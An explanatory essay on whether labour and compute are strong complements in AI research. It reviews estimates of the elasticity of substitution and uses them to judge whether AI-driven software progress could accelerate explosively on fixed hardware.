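# Are labour and capital strong complements in knowledge work? The evidence, its statistical weakness, and the case of AI research

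## Labour, capital and the elasticity of substitution

Knowledge work produces mostly information, such as a scientific result, a drug design or software. It requires people's thinking and nearly always equipment. A biologist needs a sequencer, and an AI researcher needs computer chips. Economists call the thinking and working time labour, and the durable equipment capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

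The elasticity of substitution helps determine how much faster a research team would work with ten times the people and the same equipment. The team is unlikely to work ten times faster, because the newcomers have to queue for the same machines. But some gain is plausible, since people with little machine time can plan each experiment more carefully, drop the weak ones early and get more out of every result. Under the formula that economists most often use, the team works just under twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, and more than four times as fast if it is 2. With a thousand times the people, it works about twice as fast at 0.5 and more than two hundred times as fast at 2. No laboratory could ever hire on that scale, so such a large increase had no practical relevance until AI systems began to do research work.

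### What counts as labour and as capital

In an AI company the capital is mainly chips, which the company often rents. The rent is the price of capital, as the wage is the price of labour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the spending of two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on computing for research and development in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on such computing in the first three quarters of that year. The staff figures include employees who are not researchers, so researchers' share of spending is smaller still.

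The argument depends on distinguishing several uses of computing power, or compute. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas, training compute for the final run that produces a released model, and inference compute for running finished models, whether for customers or for the company's own researchers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development part, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on exploration, which covers generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense.

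Inference compute is hard to classify as either labour or capital. The chips are capital, but when they run a model that writes research code, they produce AI labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define total labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the inference chips can run. Better algorithms raise the number of copies without any new chips. The shift towards AI labour is under way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The question for AI research is therefore whether human and AI labour together can make up for a fixed stock of experimental compute.

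### Defining σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily a firm replaces labour with capital when wages rise relative to the cost of renting equipment. It is the percentage by which the firm's ratio of capital to labour rises when the relative wage rises by 1%, assuming the firm produces a given amount as cheaply as possible. A 10% rise in the relative wage raises the ratio by about 5% if σ = 0.5 and by about 20% if σ = 2.

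The value 1 is the border because of what happens to the budget. At σ = 0.5 the firm cuts back on labour by less than the wage went up, so labour ends up with a larger share of total spending. At σ = 2 the cutback outruns the wage rise and labour's share shrinks. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. (Papers often say "gross" complements and substitutes, with the same meaning.)

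Getting from small price changes to a flood of researchers requires a formula for output. The usual choice is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", which assumes that σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) is σ in another form:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and so σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

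The conversion comes from cost minimisation. A firm minimises its costs when the last dollar spent on either input adds the same output, so the ratio of the two marginal products (the extra output from one more unit of each input) equals the ratio of their prices. In the CES function, labour's marginal product divided by capital's is ((1 − α)/α) × (K/L)^(1 − ρ). Setting this equal to the wage divided by the rental price, w/r, and solving for K/L shows that K/L is proportional to w/r raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ), which is σ. Whitfill and Wu use the same relation to estimate σ as the slope of the logarithm of K/L plotted against the logarithm of w/r.

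The debate over AI uses both the exponent and the elasticity, and they are easy to misread. An exponent of −0.4 and an elasticity of 0.7 describe almost exactly the same technology, although the first sounds like strong complementarity and the second sounds mild.

As σ approaches 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like telescopes that need one operator each, and extra operators add nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). With equal weights and capital fixed, each tenfold increase in labour then multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. When σ is very large, output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, and either one can do the whole job alone. Any σ above 1 implies that some work would get done with no equipment at all, which is implausible for experimental science and suggests that the formula is unreliable at its extremes.

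### The ceiling

If ρ is negative and K stays fixed at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so labour's term in the brackets approaches zero. Output then approaches (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals α^(1/ρ) × K, and cannot exceed it however much labour is added. With equal weights (α = 0.5), this ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). Since output starts at 1 when K and L are both 1, the ceiling is also the largest possible speed-up.

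Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research, treating the cognitive work of AI systems as labour, compute as capital, and the pace of progress in AI software as output. Most of the ceilings in the last column below appear in that paper. The other columns come from applying the same formula to finite amounts of labour, with capital fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

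| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very negative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 2.9 | 13 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
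| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ just below 1. At σ = 0.95 it is about 520,000, which is too high to matter in practice. The important question is therefore whether labour and capital are strong complements, with σ well below 1, rather than merely whether σ is below 1. The columns also diverge slowly. Output has a hard limit at σ = 0.83 and none at σ = 1, but a tenfold increase in team size would multiply output by 2.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data.

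In AI research the ceiling also limits how fast the research goes, not how far it eventually gets. A field that reaches a ceiling of 5.7 keeps making discoveries, up to 5.7 times as fast as before.

Forethought assumes equal weights throughout and treats the weight as less important than ρ, but the weight still changes the ceiling considerably. Cunningham and colleagues set out the standard result that, if a firm minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles its output, an input's share of spending equals its output elasticity (the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%). The ceiling can then be written as s^(1/ρ), where s is capital's initial cost share. Equal weights correspond to a share of one half. At Z.ai, research and development compute made up 72% of combined spending on that compute and staff. With ρ = −0.2, raising s from 0.5 to 0.72 lowers the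 ceiling from 32 to about 5. This is a rough illustration, since the spending figures include final training runs and staff who do no research, but it is clear enough that adding labour can raise output less when capital already takes most of the budget.

### What σ below 1 does not mean

AI research needs compute, but this does not imply that a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research output. In the Cobb–Douglas function, output is zero without capital, but with any positive amount of capital, enough labour can raise output to any level.

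We also can't infer σ from the fact that labour and capital make each other more productive. With ten times as many researchers, an extra machine is more valuable because more people have good uses for it. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, the marginal product of capital rises by a factor of 3.2. It rises by a factor of 3.3 at σ = 0.5, and it still doubles at σ = 2, where the inputs are substitutes. A study could therefore show that new equipment adds more output in larger teams without narrowing down σ.

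When σ is below 1, a 1% increase in an input adds a smaller percentage to output as that input becomes more plentiful relative to the other. Suppose labour and capital start with equal weights and in equal amounts, so that 1% more labour adds 0.5% to output. After a tenfold increase in labour, a further 1% adds only 0.09% if σ is 0.5, still adds 0.5% if σ is 1, and adds 0.76% if σ is 2. Estimating σ therefore requires measuring how quickly the returns to the growing input fall.

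Complementarity between labour and capital is easily confused with complementarity between tasks. Research includes choosing a question, writing code, running trials and interpreting results. If AI systems do some of these tasks superbly and others badly, the ones they do badly delay the whole project even when chips are abundant. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a shortage of human labour, which can slow research if AI agents lack, say, the "taste" to pick good ideas, from a shortage of experimental compute, which can slow it however capable the agents are. Better AI would fix the lack of taste, but it would ease the shortage of chips only indirectly, to the extent that better ideas need fewer trials.

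The confusion is made worse because the same formula fits both cases. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, one after the other, making the thinking instantaneous halves the total time, so the speed-up can never exceed 2. The speed-up follows exactly the CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.5. The formula is the same if the waiting is replaced by human tasks that AI cannot do, though the scarce input is then people. An observed slowdown therefore counts for or against strong complementarity between labour and capital only if there is some evidence about its cause.

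### Reading an estimate of σ

Any estimate of σ comes from a limited sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the assumptions hold, an interval calculated this way contains the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. One of Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.3 and lies wholly above 1. An estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.3 would be less informative. Its interval would run from 0.2 to 1.4, which is consistent with both a ceiling of 1.2 times the present pace and no ceiling at all. Confidence intervals also cover only random error, not the effect of choosing a different model. When Whitfill and Wu fitted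 a different version of the CES function to the same companies, their estimate went from 2.58 to −0.10.

### Why the answer matters for AI research

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware because AI improves AI software. Whether this can happen depends heavily on σ, and Whitfill and Wu's model shows why. Suppose an AI can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, and those copies find better algorithms, so labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed.

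In their model the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to A^φ × F^λ. A is the present quality of the algorithms, and F is research effort, a CES function of experimental compute and labour. The exponent φ (phi) describes whether ideas get harder to find: below 1, each proportional improvement is harder than the last. The exponent λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for the waste that comes from many researchers working in parallel. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions, where γ is the weight on compute:

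- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ is greater than 1;
- if σ equals 1, when φ + (1 − γ)λ is greater than 1;
- if σ is below 1, only when φ itself is greater than 1.

If φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, values chosen purely for illustration, the sum is 1.3 when σ is above 1, so progress explodes, but only 0.9 when σ equals 1, so it does not. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so in the long run the growing number of AI researchers no longer affects whether progress explodes. An explosion then requires φ to exceed 1, and that would produce one even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ fairly implausible, and the steady pace of past research is a good reason to agree.

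These are conditions for growth that never stops accelerating, which is a demanding standard. Cunningham and colleagues look instead at whether progress is accelerating at a given moment. They find that it is if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: how much algorithmic progress a given growth in research effort yields, how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms. The elasticity σ determines how quickly the response of research effort to more capable AI weakens as experimental compute runs short. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while even if labour and compute are complements. With equal weights, a σ of 0.5 would stop the acceleration before research reached twice its present pace, while a σ of 0.91 would allow a thousandfold increase.

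## The case that research is held back by the scarcer input

People who expect a low σ in AI research point to its reliance on experiments. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it, and each test uses chips. Good planning reduces the number and size of these tests, but only up to a point. Because researchers find the easiest improvements first, later ones take more tests. Forethought presents the sceptics' argument in much this way before disputing it.

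Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 trials a year and each improvement takes 100 trials, so the company makes ten improvements a year. If automated researchers plan well enough to cut that to 20 trials, the pace rises to 50 improvements a year. If 20 is the minimum, adding more researchers doesn't raise the pace further. Once the easy improvements run out and each one takes 40 trials even with perfect planning, the pace drops to 25 a year, and only more chips can restore it.

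### Which premise carries the weight

Hardly anyone disputes that AI research needs trials and that trials need chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Even *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes a shortage of experimental compute, according to one reader of Epoch AI's newsletter. But the need for trials and chips is compatible with any σ up to 1, and at σ = 1 a fixed amount of compute does not cap research output.

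Both sides also accept that ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress steady. They disagree about whether effort can keep growing on fixed hardware. The premise therefore determines what happens after research reaches a ceiling, but not whether it reaches one.

The remaining premise is that planning can save only so much compute. In the example, planning can cut the trials per improvement from 100 to no fewer than 20, which caps research at five times its original pace. A CES function has such a ceiling only if σ is below 1, so the premise amounts to assuming strong complementarity and needs its own evidence. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative, in which extra labour saves compute by choosing and designing experiments better and by using small runs to improve the large ones. These savings surely have some limit, but a limit near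 five times the original pace would hold research back far more than one near five thousand times.

### Epoch AI's formal version

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models progress as driven by thinking alone, although it concedes that experiments probably matter too. On that assumption, Epoch AI's researchers judged explosive progress on fixed hardware about as likely as not. They dropped the assumption in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where research needs both thinking and experimental data. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed a value of 0.7 from US manufacturing. At that value, they concluded, any acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

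The post gives no derivation. Forethought interpreted the claim as a ceiling of about 6 on the pace of progress, but it concerns how far efficiency gets, not how fast it rises. The CES function does yield a version of it. Let r be the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number of AI researchers grows in step with software efficiency, progress accelerates as long as r × ε is greater than 1, where ε is the percentage by which research effort rises with 1% more labour. With equal weights, K = 1 and L = 1 at the start,

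ε = L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ)

At σ = 0.7, ε starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 after a tenfold increase in labour. Acceleration therefore requires r to be above 2 at the start, above 3.7 after the tenfold increase and above 8 after a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's claim holds for any r below 3.7.

The borrowed elasticity may matter little, because progress on fixed hardware might not accelerate even at σ = 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using counts of published papers to measure research effort. Their central values lie between 1 and 3, with very wide uncertainty. They also put compute at roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ = 1, ε then stays at one-third, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 3, which is above all their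 central values. The elasticity would determine whether progress accelerates only if r were higher than these estimates. That is possible, since Ho has since raised his estimate of software progress from 3-fold to about 10-fold a year, which would at least double r if nothing else changed.

Epoch AI offers two observations in support of complementarity. First, of the software fields it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about 3- to 4-fold a year. The match suggests that experiments matter, but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it cannot show whether they complement thinking. Second, decades of better programming tools never set off an explosion in research. This is evidence about complementarity between tasks, and it is becoming dated.

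METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's rate of progress had doubled. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, compares this with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelve-fold gain in their own productivity, and expects faster coding mainly to lengthen the queue for hardware. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, infers from the same doubling that AI must have sped up the research work itself far more than twofold, because experiments still share limited compute. The doubling helped persuade the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the other direction, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

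A compute bottleneck would explain why a twelve-fold gain in productivity only doubles progress. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and other constraints could also make progress rise less than productivity. One is duplicated work, which Trammell (2026) describes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Duplicating a factory doubles the output of goods, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them.

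### Gains that depend on scale

The history of language models offers more direct evidence on how far researchers can shrink their trials. If the important advances show their value only in large training runs, small trials will miss them. Researchers measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain. A method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the training compute has a gain of 10.

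One well-known estimate is that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain. They removed components one at a time from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for advances they could not test brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

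They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which divides a training budget between a bigger model and more data, added a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms. The improvements made after the first Transformers helped by about the same factor at every size.

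The estimate extrapolates from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22, five orders of magnitude more. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured performance at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress is much firmer than the total, because it held throughout that range.

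Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) came to a similar view in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They sorted advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones. From the original publications, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Both are compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had gains of at most about 1.7 each. The researchers then tested five methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps.

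| Method | XLab's classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (steadies the signals inside the network) | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
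| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods did improve with model size, from harmful to roughly neutral. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank by almost half, which the classification does not predict, and the two sizes are too close together to reveal much about models thousands of times larger. The results are also inconsistent, because the larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower error than the baseline, which implies a gain of at least 1 under the paper's own definition, not the reported 0.96. XLab's case therefore rests mostly on its reading of the literature. On that basis, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* by Josephson (2025), who worked on the study, attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to compute-dependent advances and concludes that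 these advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An advance can bring most of its benefit at large scale and still be easy to spot at small scale, and Sanderson and colleagues themselves note that such advances may first appear in small experiments. The Transformer is an example. By their figures, training its basic version in 2017 took 3.3 × 10^18 operations, compared with 7.7 × 10^19 for the best rival in English-to-French translation, so its inventors could show its value with less compute than their competitors used. Gundlach and colleagues could see its advantage in models they trained in three days or less on eight older chips.

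The Chinchilla rule fits the bottleneck view better. It replaced a rule that researchers had derived from small models, and the performance lost by following that older rule is hardly noticeable at small scale. Even so, part of the older rule's error came from how researchers counted parameters and set up training, and more careful thought could have corrected that part without a larger run.

Scale dependence also creates a shortage of training compute, separate from the shortage of experimental compute. Even if researchers could find every advance in small trials, the largest gains would still require larger training runs, and runs can't keep growing for long on fixed hardware. Tillman estimated the effect in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017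 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the Transformer. Estimates of r that credit researchers with all past software progress are therefore too high for a world with fixed hardware. Tillman adds that the evidence could also point the other way, because today's much larger compute budgets may allow researchers to use methods that were previously out of reach, and past rates of progress are a poor guide to how much those methods would add.

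Much of the progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10^19 operations per run. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better designs 3.7. They suspect that data quality matters less in larger models, so the ratio may not hold for the leading companies. If it does, the scale argument covers less of the progress, and automated researchers could do the rest of the work by trying out one text collection after another. Ho considers both explanations important and now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to, though he doesn't rule it out.

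### Frontier experiments as the scarce input

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as its algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware, so the supposedly scarce input grows along with the AI labour. Sceptics can answer that only frontier experiments count, meaning those close in size to the largest current training runs. If each of these takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run a hundred at a time, however much its software improves.

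Forethought objects that the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow. Josephson replies that leading companies learn enough from mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of chips, which are small compared with a full training run but huge by the standards of a few years ago.

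The reply redefines the scarce input. If a useful trial must use a fixed share of the company's compute, the past decade is strong evidence against a bottleneck. If it must use a fixed number of operations, say 10^21, the past decade fits the bottleneck view well, since the supply of such trials rose steeply as companies bought chips. That supply would stop growing on fixed hardware, however efficient the software became.

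The outlook is better for automated researchers if a useful trial instead needs a model with a certain level of ability. Ho notes that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but became valuable with far more capable models. With better software, training a model to any given level of ability takes less compute, so the number of these trials would grow even if nobody bought another chip.

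## The case that abundant thinking can make up for scarce compute

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes the fullest case against a compute bottleneck. He objects to sceptics applying an elasticity from the wider economy to AI research. As he understands them, economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up from unlimited AI labour at somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is closer to zero, for several reasons that vary greatly in strength.

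### Reorganising research around cheap thinking

Most estimates of σ cover short periods. If a factory doubles its workforce without buying machines, the new workers at first get in everyone's way and σ looks low. Over time the managers rearrange the work to make use of them, and σ looks higher. Davidson, who takes this explanation from the economist Charles Jones, expects that millions of automated researchers would at first add little to a company organised around scarce human researchers, but that they could reorganise it themselves in days or weeks.

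The mathematical basis comes from Jones, in *The Shape of Production Function and the Direction of Technical Change*. Long-run production takes the Cobb–Douglas form if ideas for new techniques follow a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but never run out. A simple case shows why. Suppose each technique needs fixed proportions, so that output Y is the smaller of aK and bL, where a and b measure how much the technique gets out of each unit of capital and labour. With any single technique, σ is zero. But the best techniques found so far lie roughly along a curve on which a^m × b^n is constant, so a firm can accept a lower b in exchange for a higher a. It wastes nothing when aK = bL = Y. Putting a = Y/K and b = Y/L into the curve gives

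Y^(m + n) = constant × K^m × L^n

which is a Cobb–Douglas function. A firm with a flood of labour switches to techniques that get more out of each machine, and its output has no ceiling.

This works only if the firm can find the new techniques. In AI research, a method that gets more progress out of each chip is a research result, and someone has to test it on chips. Fast thinking shortens the rest of the reorganisation but not those tests. The result also assumes that a and b are statistically independent across ideas, and without that assumption the long-run elasticity need not be 1. So the argument makes a σ near 1 believable for an economy over decades, but gives much less reason to expect one for a company with a fixed stock of chips over a few months.

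Davidson also gives an extreme example in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no compute for experiments. He grants that this is impractical. It is also self-defeating, because AI researchers run on chips too and would use far more computing power to imagine an experiment than to run it.

### More workers and better workers

Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Over that range the competing values are almost indistinguishable. With equal weights and fixed capital, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.40 if it is 0.83 and by 1.41 if it is 1. A software intelligence explosion would raise labour by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. Davidson is right to distrust the extrapolation, but the elasticity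 could as easily fall as rise when labour becomes plentiful. If it fell, progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

His better point is that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explores this through a thought experiment about three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

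| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median of today's leading companies | similar to today's leading companies | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

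AutomatedCorp has fifty years and a fiftieth of the chips, which represents one year in which its staff think fifty times faster. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much thinking slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. The essay's best guess is a speedup of about 20 times.

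A sceptic can accept that a large cut in labour would slow research greatly but deny that a large increase would speed it up as much, because strong complementarity implies this asymmetry. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth slows research about fourfold, while a tenfold increase speeds it up only 2.4-fold. For thousandfold changes the figures are about 200 and 4.9. The essay replies that human researchers would have to be, by coincidence, right at the bend in the curve. But companies choose how much to spend on staff and on chips, and a company that spends sensibly will end up near the bend, where both are still worth buying. The essay also addresses this point, arguing that it probably matters little because companies can't buy staff who think fifty times faster at any price.

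One commenter gave another reason to doubt the intuition about SlowCorp. With 625,000 chips per researcher, SlowCorp would struggle today because current working practices are suited to today's ratio of people to chips. If it had developed with that many chips per researcher, it would have automated much more of its experimentation. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is very hard to guess by how much.

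If one brilliant researcher counts as a hundred ordinary ones, greater intelligence raises L but not the ceiling on output. The ceiling rises only if better thinking gets more information out of each unit of compute, which is equivalent to having more capital. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected such gains from better experimental design, catching subtle bugs and stopping hopeless runs early. They also expected the time experiments take to run to remain a constraint, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that time.

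### Davidson's range for ρ

Davidson estimates ρ by asking how much faster AI software could improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers appeared today and the stock of chips stayed the same. They could run smaller experiments, design better ones, optimise every part of the software and invent new approaches. Most of these options have no counterpart in a washing-machine factory. He finds it implausible that the maximum is below 10 times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. With equal weights on labour and compute, a maximum of about 30 corresponds to ρ = −0.2, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1.

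Davidson's value for ρ restates his judgement about the ceiling, which is the quantity in dispute. He notes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Converting the ceiling into ρ also depends on weighting compute and labour equally. If compute has a weight of 0.72, its share of spending at Z.ai, a ceiling of 30 requires ρ to be about −0.1. Anyone who shares Davidson's intuition about the ceiling should therefore put ρ closer to zero than he does.

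His last argument is that progress needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck. In a CES function with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits output. But AI companies can improve their systems in several ways, such as extrapolating from small trials, generating better data or improving the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work). If even one of these needs little compute, researchers can focus their labour on it.

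The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the returns to that one route diminish. Suppose the route accounts for 5% of today's progress. If its output grew in proportion to labour, a thousandfold increase in labour would make that route alone yield 50 times today's total pace. If its output grew only with labour to the power of 0.4, which is about the harshest penalty for parallel work considered in the LessWrong essay, the route would yield 0.8 times today's total pace, and overall progress would less than double. A route can also reach a limit. Scaffolding, for example, can improve a given model's performance only so far.

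Davidson holds that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. But the difference is already about threefold with a thousand times the labour, when research runs 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it runs 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times as fast at ρ = 0.

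Davidson puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines the explosion as a rise of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year, without more hardware. If software normally becomes 10 times as efficient each year, progress would have to average more than five times its normal pace. If it normally becomes three times as efficient, progress would have to average more than ten times its normal pace. If ρ = −0.4, the pace can rise at most 5.7-fold, which would rule out an explosion in the second case and barely allow one in the first. Davidson also believes that if ρ is zero, the returns to research are comfortably high enough for an explosion, but Ho and Whitfill's estimates leave this in doubt.

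### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

A reader of Forethought's post raised an objection based on the field's history. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labour at the frontier has grown by three or perhaps four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago.

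In a CES function, a low σ fits this history badly. Suppose compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, and compute then grew 10^8-fold and labour 10^3.5-fold. With ρ = −0.4, 1% more compute would now add only 0.016% to research output, and a cost-minimising company would spend 1.6% of its research budget on chips. With ρ = −0.2, it would spend 11%. OpenAI's actual share is roughly two-thirds. Assuming equal importance today instead fits no better, because it implies that extra researchers were almost worthless in 2012.

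The formula could still hold. Better tools may have made each researcher so much more productive that effective labour kept up with compute. The relative price of compute has also fallen sharply, so companies would have bought more chips per researcher at any σ above zero. The price fall explains the rising ratio of chips to staff, but not why chips take up a large share of the budget.

Davidson called the objection compelling against the simple model in his post, and said that it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He considered it weaker against a model in which the scarce input is frontier experiments. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, the number a company can run is

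E = 100 × (the company's total compute) / (the compute of a frontier training run)

Both quantities on the right have grown enormously, so E has hardly changed over the decade and may have fallen. Davidson guesses that labour grew about a hundredfold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and a decline in average quality. With ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour relative to E reduces the effect of 1% more labour from 0.5% to 0.28%. Labour would be less valuable than before but still well worth hiring, which is roughly what AI companies' behaviour suggests. This version also explains why they spend ever more on chips, since they need more compute just to keep E constant.

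The history is therefore strong evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, but it provides very little evidence against strong complementarity between labour and frontier experiments. The remaining argument against the frontier version is another thought experiment, in which aliens have our computers but brains that run ten times slower, and their best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If frontier experiments and labour were strong complements, these aliens would have more chips than they could use and would gain almost nothing from extra ones. Davidson finds that implausible, because they could use the chips to search through network designs automatically, much as evolution produced brains by trial and error without any thinking. He regards this as probably the best argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one, since defenders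 of that version can insist that extra chips would be useless to the aliens.

### When better software supplies both inputs

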